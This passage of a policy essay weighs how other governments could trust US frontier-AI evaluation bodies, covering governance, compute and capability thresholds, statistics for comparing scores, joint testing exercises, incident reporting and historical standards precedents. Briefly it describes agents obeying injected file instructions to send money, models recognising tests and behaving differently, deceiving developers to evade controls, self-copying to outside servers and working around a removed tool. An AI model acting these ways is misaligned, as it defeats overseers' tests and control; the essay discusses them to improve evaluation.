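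This is probably the most useful of the funding proposals for a foreign government, because it could adopt only part of the proposal, such as the specifications and tools, and have its own institute run the evaluations. The drawback is complexity, since three organisations have to coordinate while the models change every few months. Someone also has to find neutral funding, and the authors concede that no institution has yet done frontier evaluation at scale.

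Public funding avoids the conflict of interest, a strong point in favour of OpenAI's plan, but it leaves the body dependent on Congress to renew its budget. In a critique that shares the title of OpenAI's paper, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) argues that the mandatory evaluation would bind only as far as CAISI had the capacity to carry it out, since developers may release a model when the deadline passes. A government abroad could refuse any model that had not completed the evaluation, but its hospitals and businesses would then wait longer for it than American ones.

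Industry can influence a public body by means other than money. Khan notes that under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop some of its methods with the companies it was measuring. She thinks the government could acquire the access and talent it needs to evaluate models itself, and that this might be faster than building a market of private assessors because there are only about five frontier laboratories.

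### Who sits on the board

Hassabis and Google both want independent people on the board, but neither says how many. Thomas proposes that independent governors outnumber those from industry by two or three. Member companies would elect the industry governors, perhaps after an initial period in which each founding company has a seat. Giving every firm a seat would make it easier for one of them to push rules that hurt its rivals.

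A majority of public governors protects less than it appears to. Kat Duffy points out in Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues' *Lawfare Daily* (2026) that it works only if they want different things from the industry governors, which isn't always the case. FINRA's public governors include a former chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler and a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley. The board's chair is an industry governor, the chief operating officer of the brokerage Raymond James. These people may be excellent governors, and someone has to understand the business. But if a similar body for AI had former executives of OpenAI and Google in its public seats, a foreign government would have reason to doubt that the public side was in charge.

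Thomas's selection process could make this worse. A candidate for an independent seat would need majority support from both the sitting independent governors and the industry governors. He wants this because companies will respect the decisions of people they have accepted. But it would also let companies keep out anyone they expected to be tough on them. The supervising agency could veto a candidate, but it could not install one whom the industry had rejected.

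Government agencies have no industry governors, so they don't have this difficulty. Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans, the question is instead who can influence the agency.

### Who can overrule it

A foreign government worries that Washington might press the national body to pass a favoured company's model, or to fail a foreign model for reasons of trade policy.

Thomas argues that an agency can no longer protect against either. The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, so Thomas would make the private body independent instead. Its governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. CAISI's recent history supports Thomas's concern. Its director resigned in July 2026 after about three months, Kahn reported, and the administration had already replaced its first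 choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic.

Anthropic suggests several legal safeguards for an agency. The agency might have to ask a court to impose a remedy, with temporary orders available in an emergency. It could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own judgment of the danger. It would also have to treat equally capable models the same, whoever built them. This equal-treatment rule is the most valuable to other countries, because a French or Korean developer could challenge unfair treatment in court. The safeguards would make the agency slower, and because it could not act on its own assessment, it might be unable to stop a dangerous release if the outside evaluator had missed the problem.

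Under OpenAI's proposal, the evaluator would not decide whether a model can be released. This looks weak from Washington, but it matters less to a foreign government, which can read the published findings and decide for itself whether to allow the model. CAISI might also face less political pressure if a bad result did not automatically keep an American product off the market. However, a company has little reason to fix a problem if it can publish the finding and release the model anyway, and nobody would stop it in a country with no effective regulator.

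The possible slowdown in Hassabis's plan would raise the same issue most sharply, because a mostly American group of companies and officials would make a decision that affects every country. Thomas notes that coordination on safety would need an exception from antitrust law, which only Congress can fully provide.

### The constitutional objection

Some American lawyers think a private regulator of this kind is unlawful, which should concern other governments too. If a US court struck down the body, regulators in any country that had accepted its certificates would have to find another basis for every approval that relied on them.

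Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, makes the strongest case against modeling an AI regulator on FINRA. The Appointments Clause of the US Constitution governs how people who hold real executive power must take office, usually with Senate confirmation. FINRA's officials examine firms, enforce federal securities law and write regulations, but none of them took office that way. Morgan therefore concludes that FINRA is unconstitutional and that an AI regulator modeled on it would have the same defect. His employer, the Washington Legal Foundation, has made this argument in court in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

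A second objection comes from the private nondelegation doctrine. Under this doctrine, Congress may let private organisations help with regulation, but it may not give them power over unwilling parties without a government body in charge. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes how the doctrine has already limited FINRA. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI body that could keep a model off the market would have comparable power over a company's survival.

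Thomas designed his supervising agency largely to meet this second objection. The agency would have to approve every new rule, and it could write its own if the private body failed to produce an adequate one. It could also enforce the rules directly against developers, and it would hear appeals before the courts did. These powers answer the nondelegation problem well, but they do much less to answer Morgan, who objects to people outside the president's control exercising executive power. Thomas wants a board that the president can't remove. Letting the president appoint and remove the governors might satisfy Morgan, but it would give up the independence that made the private form attractive.

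Close supervision has a drawback too. According to the Cato Institute, the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges largely free to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the government's role to a shotgun kept behind the door. After self-regulation left gaps, Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975, and the agency has since shaped more and more of the rules. Supervision of an AI body could tighten in the same way, leaving the body about as slow as the federal agency it was supposed to improve on.

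The Cato Institute would avoid this by dividing the work among several specialised private bodies, which would develop and run the tests. Each would answer to an agency that already knows the subject, perhaps CISA for cyber risks and the health department for biological risks. CAISI would define which models count as frontier and set a minimum standard for every evaluation. The government would either make any decision that forces a company to act, such as suspending a release, or promptly review it before it took effect. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI likewise argues that the government must approve any private evaluators and keep the authority to act when they fail.

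This division suits international use rather well. Other countries mainly need reliable test results from the United States, and they have their own laws for fines and bans. A private body that only tests is also much less open to constitutional challenge than one that can bar a company from the market. However, a foreign government would have to judge several American bodies instead of one. Developers might also take their models to the most lenient body, a risk that the Cato Institute acknowledges.

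### Access to models and findings

Evaluators today mostly see what companies choose to show them. Nguyen and colleagues describe how each developer grants access one release at a time, under a confidentiality agreement. They propose putting access and several years of funding in the same agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result. The agreement would also cover unreleased models that the company uses internally.

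Hassabis's 30 days of access is a maximum, so a developer could hand over its model a week before launch and still comply. A serious test for biological risk, such as the trial with novices described earlier, could easily take longer. Anthropic's proposal would give the outside evaluator the developer's most capable models, an unredacted version of its latest risk report and reasonable answers to questions. It would also list failing to give the evaluator enough time or access as a violation. A foreign government could rely on that requirement more than on any fixed number of days, if someone enforced it.

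Better access creates a security problem, however. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the most valuable espionage targets in the world. Some of its findings would also be dangerous in themselves, since a detailed report on how a model helps to make a pathogen is close to a set of instructions. But if officials classify everything, other countries get nothing they can check. Nguyen and colleagues want three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. They want these in place before the first sensitive finding arrives because, they argue, secrecy tends to expand when nobody has defined its limits at the start.

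The body with the most knowledge of a model may therefore face the tightest limits on what it can tell foreign governments. Public ratings would help only if those governments had some other reason to trust the people who produce them, which is one of the main arguments for letting allies inside the body.

### Seats for allies

Nguyen and colleagues expect governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards. They would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest organisations from the beginning. On the podcast, Duffy argued that a body reflecting only the US government and US companies might produce a good technical standard, but that the standard would need political legitimacy to be trusted.

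A serious argument against giving other countries seats is that their governments might follow an AI body without them if it were good enough. Kahn notes that many countries' drug regulators rely heavily on decisions by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). But those regulators can judge the FDA's work against an established method, the clinical trial. Elham Tabassi, a former chief AI adviser at NIST, said an AI body would have to develop its measurement methods while using them. When the methods are this immature, it matters more who chooses them.

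The body's choice of which risks to test for also matters. The EU's code of practice includes harmful manipulation, which is not one of the four risks Anthropic's framework covers. Google wants its FARO to concentrate on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and would leave most other harms to existing law. A European government could trust every result from such a body and still have to arrange more tests. If it had a seat, it could ask for the missing tests before the testing programme was settled.

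Thomas is much stricter, at least on companies. Foreign firms would have to follow the rules in the United States but would have no votes or board seats. His reasons are that foreign nationals can't get the security clearances that sensitive tests require, and that foreign firms should not help write rules for the US market that American courts will enforce. He adds that foreign companies already list their shares on US exchanges under rules they did not write.

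His proposal and the CFR proposal conflict less than they seem to. He is mostly concerned with companies, particularly a Chinese company voting on US rules or testing an American model's hacking abilities, while the CFR proposal concerns allied governments. Still, his point about security clearances would apply to a British official as well as to a Chinese executive. The three-way split could address this by giving allied governments votes in the organisation that writes the specifications, where most of the work need not be secret, but no vote on whether a particular company had broken American law. FINRA's board suggests that foreign nationality need not be a bar, since one of its public governors, Maureen Jensen, used to run Ontario's securities regulator, though she sits as an individual and does not represent Canada.

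Giving allies seats on the board would have drawbacks for both sides. Washington would have to choose which allies to invite and explain its choice to the rest, and a board with several governments on it would probably agree on new tests more slowly. Congress might also object to foreign governments voting in a body that American companies had to obey. An ally with one seat among 22 would have a good view of how the body worked but very little power to change it, and would find it harder to reject a result that its own representative had helped to produce.

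## Writing tests that other countries can repeat

A government that doubts an American test result can try to repeat the test. Suppose a new model passes the US body's test, then fails what an institute in Seoul believes is the same test. The model may be more dangerous than the Americans thought. But the Koreans may also have tested a later version, given it a web browser that the Americans withheld, spent longer looking for prompts that draw out the dangerous behavior, or counted the model's half-finished attempts as successes. If the standard leaves these choices open, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

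There is some agreement on what testers should disclose. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the system tested, its tools and the software that runs it, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available, and the checks on the results. OpenAI also helped found the Appia Foundation, which will write open specifications that turn international standards into criteria an assessor can apply. If one institute disclosed everything on OpenAI's list, a second could copy its set-up. But two institutes could each fully disclose different set-ups, so a common standard also has to specify which set-up to use and which models need testing.

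### Which models have to take the test

The simplest threshold is the amount of computation a developer uses to train the model. The developer can estimate it before training starts, and nobody has to agree on what "dangerous" means. But a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law and several of the US proposals.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. That is a good reason to doubt the higher figure. A law that covers developers would still apply to a company with one model above the threshold. But if testing were required only for models that exceed the threshold,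 most of the year's releases from a leading developer would be exempt. Lowering the threshold would cover more of them, but also older, less efficient models that can do much less.

Countries would also have to count the same computation toward a training threshold. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, or run thousands of experiments before the final training run. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) address the related problem of defining which computing a limit on AI progress should cover. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities to avoid it, and they would rather include some harmless computing than miss some that matters. A training threshold needs the same protection against developers who relabel computation to stay below it.

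In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should instead compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If it gives the correct token probability p, its error is −ln p, which is 0 when p is 1 and about 0.69 when p is 0.5. The average error is the log-perplexity, also called the loss.

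On OpenAI's main test data, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The company's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further surprises between 0.70 and 0.68. He wants developers to agree on a level that none of them will cross until they have better ways to monitor models.

This has serious problems as a basis for an international threshold, and Pachocki acknowledges several of them. Developers use different test data, and OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, which a foreign institute can't obtain. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that developers also split text into tokens differently, which changes the score. Measuring the error per character would fix the token problem but not the difference in data.

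The bigger difficulty is that perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki that the loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. He compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of a capability index:

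| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the loss once a limit depended on it, and that limiting pretraining might lead them to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores.

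Hassabis would set the threshold by capability, which is closer to what governments care about. The index Kaplan used is based on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. But such scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.2 Pro at about 155 (range 153 to 157) and Gemini 3 Pro at about 153 (range 151 to 155), so a threshold of 154 would fall inside both ranges. An index that mixes many subjects also cannot show whether a model is dangerous in one of them, such as virology.

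Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023, according to Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

This is especially awkward for safety because developers often justify a release by showing that a model cannot do something. Once a model completes nearly every task in a test, the test no longer shows an upper limit on its abilities. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* discusses this problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation group METR (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), likewise finds that abilities useful for AI research are getting harder to measure.

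A capability threshold is also somewhat circular, since someone has to test a model to find out whether it needs testing. Using both kinds of threshold probably makes sense. Models above a low computing threshold, perhaps 10²⁵ operations or below, could take a short and cheap set of capability tests. Which models face the expensive tests and the heavier duties would depend on the results.

### Two scores on either side of a limit

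Suppose countries have agreed on all this, and a model meets the standard if it completes no more than 20 of 100 hacking tasks. An institute in London tests a model and records 17 successes. An institute in Seoul tests the same model and records 24. The model appears to pass in Britain and fail in Korea.

Neither result shows whether the true success rate is above or below 20%. The 100 tasks are only a sample of those the institutes could have chosen, so each score has a margin of error. The 95% interval, a range that should contain the true success rate in 95 out of 100 such tests, runs from about 11% to 26% for London and from about 17% to 33% for Seoul, so both intervals include 20%.

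The two results don't contradict each other either. The standard error of the gap between them is

√(0.17 × 0.83/100 + 0.24 × 0.76/100) ≈ 0.057,

or 5.7 percentage points. By the usual convention, the gap would have to be about 11 points before the institutes could rule out chance, and it is only seven. To have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 17% from one of 24%, each institute would need about

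(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.17 × 0.83 + 0.24 × 0.76)/0.07² ≈ 520 tasks.

The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of finding a real difference. Showing that the model is under the limit takes even more tasks. London's score would have to stay at 17% over nearly 700 tasks before its whole interval fell below 20%.

These figures are correct only if the tasks are independent. If 30 of the 100 tasks depend on the same trick, the true uncertainty is larger. If both institutes used the same tasks, neither could draw an easier set by luck, so the comparison would be more precise. But it would not show how the model does on other tasks.

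The standard therefore needs a rule for results near the limit. Either of two rules would give London and Seoul the same answer here. Under the strict rule, a model passes only if its whole interval is below 20%, so this model would fail in both countries. Under the lenient rule, a model fails only if its whole interval is above 20%, so this model would pass in both. But the lenient rule rewards developers for running shorter tests, because a shorter test has a wider interval and the model is more likely to pass. The strict rule gives them a reason to pay for longer tests, which seems much better where the danger is severe.

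Long tests are feasible when software runs the tasks, but not when people do. In the hypothetical weapons trial, the limit was a gap of five percentage points between two groups of novices. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry association Frontier Model Forum, calls this kind of trial a threat simulation. If 10% of the novices succeeded without the model and 15% with it, detecting the difference reliably would take nearly 700 people in each group. Few institutes could afford that, so the standard would need to set a wider margin or combine the trial with other evidence.

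### What happened when institutes tested together

Government AI institutes have some experience of joint testing. Their international network has published three exercises: a pilot by the United States, Britain and Singapore in November 2024, tests of how models behave in different languages in February 2025, and tests of AI agents in July 2025, in which the United States did not take part. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later published exercise.

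In February 2025, Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on its own platform, and other institutes judged the answers in languages they knew. Kenyan reviewers found that models answering in Kiswahili sometimes added a disclaimer and then gave part of the harmful instructions, a pattern that a simple count of refusals could easily have missed.

The more ambitious July exercise, described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the agent had an innocent job but read a file containing a hidden instruction to send money to a stranger. A third group was innocent but easy to get wrong, for example when two contacts had the same name. The tools were simulated, so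 no real money or data moved.

A large closed model acted acceptably in 33% to 57% of cases, depending on the language, and a smaller open-weight model did so in 14% to 35%. The exercise is useful largely because it shows why these figures are hard to interpret. An agent could fail a task by doing something harmful, refusing an innocent request or being unable to use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. A low score could therefore mean that a model was dangerous or incompetent, and a regulator would respond very differently to each.

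Scoring caused more trouble. Two other models acted as judges, and human reviewers checked their scores. The larger judge disagreed with the humans in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than people, though in Mandarin they were stricter. The judges disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so a government that relied on automated scoring would know least about safety in those languages. The humans also disagreed among themselves, sometimes about whether an agent that sent personal data to a doctor had done anything wrong.

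Translation caused some of the differences between languages. Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the tool the agent had to use, so the tool failed. Each model had only one run in each language, and a difference of two percentage points amounted to about three tasks.

Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran hacking tests on two open models, labelled E and F, and varied the settings to see which ones affected the results. The choice of benchmark mattered most. With the other settings unchanged, Model E solved about 67% of the tasks in a set called Intercode and about 10% in a harder one called Cybench. If a standard set a limit of 20%, the model would exceed it on Intercode but not on Cybench. China's pass mark for chatbots has a similar weakness, because each provider assembles its own question bank and two banks can differ greatly in difficulty.

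Other settings had less predictable effects. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, from the lowest setting to the highest reduced Model E's average Intercode score by about 39% but hardly affected Model F. When the institutes removed the tool for running Python, the agents often ran it through the command line instead. Testers therefore need to specify the whole computer environment, because a standard that only lists permitted tools is not enough.

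The number of attempts an agent gets can also change the result. On Intercode, Model E solved 39 of the 79 tasks in some attempts and failed them in others. Counting a task as solved if the agent succeeds at least once in ten attempts gives a much higher score than taking the average. For hacking, the higher score seems more relevant, because a real attacker can keep trying. Extra attempts also reduce noise, although Seah and colleagues found little improvement in the average after five.

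Raising Model E's budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens made almost no difference on Cybench, but the token budget is only part of the effort that goes into drawing out a model's abilities. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* makes separate forecasts for models with basic set-ups and for models with optimised tools, prompts and surrounding software. A standard should state which of these it measures. For dangerous abilities, it should probably measure the optimised version, since a determined criminal would do the same work.

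Faults in a test can affect the score as much as the model does. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed Intercode attempts and 13% of Model E's. The instructions for one task were to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", and this alone caused four of the ten attempts at that task to fail. Such mistakes are especially serious in a test for dangerous abilities, because they lower the score and make the model seem safer. Before an institute certifies a low score, it should show that every task was possible.

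These exercises were about methods, and they did not show that two institutes would independently reach the same result. Singapore ran the main fraud and leakage tests for everyone. Seah and colleagues did not name the models, so an outside laboratory cannot rerun the tests. Some participants would also have struggled to repeat the work. Kenya contributed ten new fraud tasks, but Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any exercise. Their paper recommends giving every participant direct access to the models and having each lead at least one part of the testing. A useful next exercise would have several institutes test the same named model separately and compare results only at the end.

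Singapore has proposed an international standard for testing methods, ISO/IEC 42119-8. Starting with the method is sensible because a method can last longer than any set of questions. The standard could require several runs, a human check on automated judges and a stated margin of error, while governments kept their own limits and replaced the tasks as models improved. But two institutes could follow the same method with task sets as different as Intercode and Cybench. For their results to match, they would also need a common way to compare the difficulty of their tasks.

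### Published tests and secret ones

Anyone can repeat a published test, find its errors and check whether a result is right. But a developer can also train a model on it, either deliberately or because the questions are widely available online. The July exercise used mostly public tasks, which was reasonable for studying methods but would be risky for deciding whether a model may go on sale.

Hassabis wants the US body to have secret tests for this reason. But a foreign institute cannot repeat a test it has never seen. Secrecy also hides bad questions, so a misnamed file like the one in Intercode could go unnoticed for years. The tests are also hard to keep secret, because a tester who runs the questions on a developer's servers has shown them to the developer.

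One compromise would be to publish the method and some sample tasks, while each institute writes its own secret tasks to the same specification. A developer would then have to fool several institutes to pass everywhere. To check whether two secret sets are equally hard, the institutes could run the same few open-weight models on both. If one of these models scored 15% in London and 30% in Seoul, the institutes would need to adjust the sets before using either on a new model.

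The US body could also publish old tests when it replaces them. If it introduces new tests every quarter, as Hassabis suggests, foreign institutes could check last quarter's results without seeing the current questions. That would work well for most hacking tasks. Detailed biological tasks may be too dangerous to publish even after they are replaced, so institutes would have to share those under security rules.

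A model can notice that it is being tested even when the questions are hidden. In the July exercise, in at least two runs of the large model in English and five of the small one, the agent showed that it had recognised the simulation. One agent agreed to create a fake identity while cautioning that people should use such simulations responsibly.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reasoned about a test's purpose obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in use. If this pattern holds more widely, behavioural tests are more useful for ranking models than for supporting a fixed pass mark such as "disobeys no more than 1% of warnings". Regulators would need to compare test results with records from actual use before setting such a mark.

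### Certifying the model or its developer

Because models change so often, some of the experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed leaned towards certifying the developer's organisation. An auditor would check whether the company tests every model, acts on the results, protects its models from theft and reports incidents. The certificate would stay useful through many updates, and a foreign auditor could examine much of the evidence without access to dangerous details.

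However, a careful company can build a dangerous model. A hospital in Nairobi would learn very little from a certificate for the organisation about whether a model would help someone attack the hospital's computers. If developers set their own standards, the certificate could also have the weakness ARI found in the American state laws.

Certifying the model gives the hospital a more direct answer, but it requires a rule for how much a model can change before it needs a new certificate. Testing every small update would overwhelm the testers, while requiring a new test only after new pretraining would miss some large gains in capability. Kaplan's figures for GPT-4o and o1 show a rise of more than 15 points on the capability index with almost no change in pretraining loss.

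The two kinds of certificate work better together. The model could undergo a full test whenever its score on a short capability test rises sharply, or the developer adds a major new tool, such as control of a computer, or removes a safeguard. The audit of the developer would then check whether the company had run the short tests honestly and reported every change that should have triggered a full one. Placing external auditors inside developers, as Kaplan suggests, would help because someone on site is more likely to notice a change that the company has called minor. For an open-weight model, though, the developer's later conduct matters much less, because other people can alter their copies without telling anyone. The test before release therefore has to be more demanding, and should include attempts to remove the safeguards and retrain the model for harmful work.

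### What counts as an incident

Tests before release will miss some problems, so countries also need to learn from what goes wrong afterwards, but at present they define incidents differently. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by theft of a model or loss of control over it. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

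For example, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website. If nobody was hurt, the intrusion would probably fall outside most of California's definition, but it might count in the EU if it breached people's data-protection rights. Britain's planned rules would also cover near misses, so an attempt that the website had blocked might count there too. A country with the broadest definition would report the most incidents, and its developers could look the most dangerous simply because they disclosed the most.

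A common definition could build on the OECD's distinction between an AI incident, which has led to harm, and an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to harm. The second category is very important for frontier AI. If a model copied itself to an outside server and staff deleted the copy an hour later, there might be no harm, but other developers would still want to know how it happened.

Severity levels would help authorities decide which reports to read first. The nuclear industry has an international scale with seven levels, each roughly ten times as severe as the one below. For AI, two scores would be clearer than one, with the first for the harm done and the second for the harm that could easily have followed. The escaped copy, for example, would score near the bottom on the first and near the top on the second. Developers would be tempted to play down the second score, so an AI institute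 should be able to change it.

The levels could also set the reporting deadlines, which differ even between California and New York. The EU's code of practice already sets deadlines by type of incident, with two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. Even if deadlines still differed, a developer could send one report to several governments by using a shared form that covers the model version, its tools, what the model did and how staff stopped it. The form should also record whether the event happened during testing. California's rule on deception leaves out behaviour that a test was designed to provoke, while the October practices from CAISI and its partners cover escapes during testing. Such an escape can be as dangerous as one after release if the agent reaches a real computer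 outside the laboratory.

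## How one country's rules became international in other industries

A test that laboratories in London and Seoul could repeat exactly would still be an American test until other countries adopted it. In other industries, a British standard for information security, a British and American rule on bank capital, and an American rule on oil tankers all became international. A Chinese rule on wireless security did not, although China had a large market and the rule addressed a real security problem.

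### Britain's information-security standard

BSI published BS 7799 in 1995 as a voluntary code of practice for keeping an organisation's information secure, with advice on matters such as controlling access to computer systems and planning for disruptions. BSI later added a second part with requirements that an outside auditor could check, so that a company could earn a certificate to show its customers. By about 2000, large certification companies such as Lloyd's Register and Bureau Veritas were doing these audits, according to a paper from GIAC, which certifies security professionals.

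The British text became international through the fast track, which sends a finished standard straight to a ballot instead of back to a drafting committee. Britain proposed the first part to ISO and the IEC in October 1999. The proposal won the required majority in a ballot that closed in August 2000, and after eight minor changes the text became ISO/IEC 17799. BSI then adopted ISO/IEC 17799 as a British Standard. Its catalogue entry for *Information technology. Code of practice for information security management* (2001) lists the British and international texts as identical.

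Other countries voted for BS 7799 though no law pushed them to. Many organisations already used it, and demand grew for a standard from an internationally recognised body, according to IT Business.

Only the first part went to the ballot. It gave advice and set no requirements, which probably made it easier to support, but also meant that no company could be certified against it. Companies could be certified against the second part, but its international version, ISO/IEC 27001, appeared only in 2005, according to BSI's *Celebrating the outreach of information security management standards*. That was ten years after the first British standard.

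Britain also gave up some control. In October 2000 its trade department stopped supporting c:cure, the national certification scheme, in favour of a European guideline that auditors also used in the United States and Africa. After that, a British committee that wanted to change the international text had to persuade the other members.

### The bank capital pact

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A bank with less capital is more fragile but can charge less for loans. *Resolving the regulator's dilemma* (Kapstein, 1989) gives the example of two banks that each hold $100 in assets and have shareholders who demand a 50% return. The bank with $5 of capital has to earn $2.50, while the bank with $2.50 of capital has to earn only $1.25 and can undercut its rival. A country that raises its capital requirement alone therefore puts its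 own banks at a disadvantage.

The central banks of the Group of Ten (G10), the leading industrial countries of the time, had a committee in Basel that worked on such problems. They had set it up at the end of 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt disturbed international markets. By the end of 1986, the committee had spent two years on ways to measure capital without reaching agreement.

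The United States and Britain then reached an agreement by themselves in three months. On 8 January 1987 they published a proposal that sorted a bank's assets into five risk categories, weighted at 0%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100%. Supervisors would add up the weighted assets and require capital equal to a minimum share of the total. They would also count promises such as guarantees, which banks had been keeping off their balance sheets. A published minimum would apply to all banks in both countries, and each bank would also have its own confidential minimum, usually higher. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) expressed hope that other countries, "notably Japan", would follow.

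Much of this was already British practice. The Christian Science Monitor's *Britain, US chart regulations to ease risks in global banking* reports that the Bank of England had calculated a similar ratio for years, but that judging banks by the riskiness of their loans was new in the United States. The Americans had published their own proposals in January 1986, so both countries had a worked-out method before they began to negotiate.

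The Basel Committee published a draft for all its members in December 1987, and the G10 governors approved the final Accord in July 1988, 18 months after the pact. It set minimum capital at 8% of risk-weighted assets, which banks had to reach by the end of 1992. A bank with $100 million in assets weighted at 100% and another $100 million weighted at 50% has $150 million in risk-weighted assets, so it needs $12 million in capital. The Accord was not a treaty, and each country had to put it into its own rules. The Basel Committee sent the text to supervisors worldwide, encouraging them to adopt it. Virtually every country with active international banks eventually adopted it, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee*.

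Scholars disagree about why the other countries went along. Kapstein attributes it to cooperation led by two powerful countries. New financial products had made national rules largely ineffective, supervisors had come to understand the risks in similar ways, and each government was tempted to deregulate to attract business. On this view, a common rule left every country better off because each could make its banks safer without losing business to the others.

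Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that there were no joint gains. They think American politicians proposed an international rule to solve a political problem at home and to shift income from Japanese banks to American ones. In their account, other countries agreed only after the United States used its power in financial markets to rule out the status quo.

There is good evidence of American and European pressure on Japan. Kapstein's own notes cite an August 1987 Wall Street Journal headline about Japanese banks building up capital in response to it. But pressure doesn't explain why supervisors had a usable method ready, or why so many countries outside the G10 adopted it. The committee's official history gives two motives, financial stability and the wish to remove "a source of competitive inequality". Pressure probably explains why Japan accepted a common rule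 so quickly, and the supervisors' shared understanding explains much of what the rule contained.

The new standard also displaced older ones. Before Basel, most European countries used many tools to keep banks safe, including lending limits, reserve requirements and rules on how much cash a bank had to keep available. In *From Basel to bailouts* (2015), Kobrak and Troege argue that the Accord shifted attention away from these tools by concentrating on capital and credit risk. Banks entered the 2008 financial crisis with too little cash and too much debt, and the committee then wrote international liquidity rules.

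The capital ratio also became less reliable. A 1996 amendment let banks use their own models to calculate part of their requirement, and the next version of the Accord gave such models a larger role. During the crisis many people stopped believing the ratios that banks reported, and the committee found what its history calls "a worrying degree of variability" in the calculations. In 2017 it limited how far a bank's own models could lower its requirement. The United States had helped start the process, but Americans disagreed about whether to follow these last reforms. Critics objected that US requirements were already high and that raising them would restrict lending, according to Money and Banking's *Basel Endgame*.

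### Double hulls for oil tankers

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, as the National Academies recount. The Act required oil tankers ordered after 30 June 1990 to have two hulls with a space between them, so that a hole in the outer hull would not necessarily release oil. It also phased existing single-hull tankers out of US trade from 1995, excluding most of the larger ones after 2010.

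The law applied to every tanker in US waters, including foreign ships. The United States accounted for about 30% of the oil moved by sea, and foreign-owned or foreign-registered tankers carried more than 99% of its seaborne imports, according to the National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998). A Greek or Norwegian owner who ordered a single-hull tanker in 1991 could not have used it to serve the US market.

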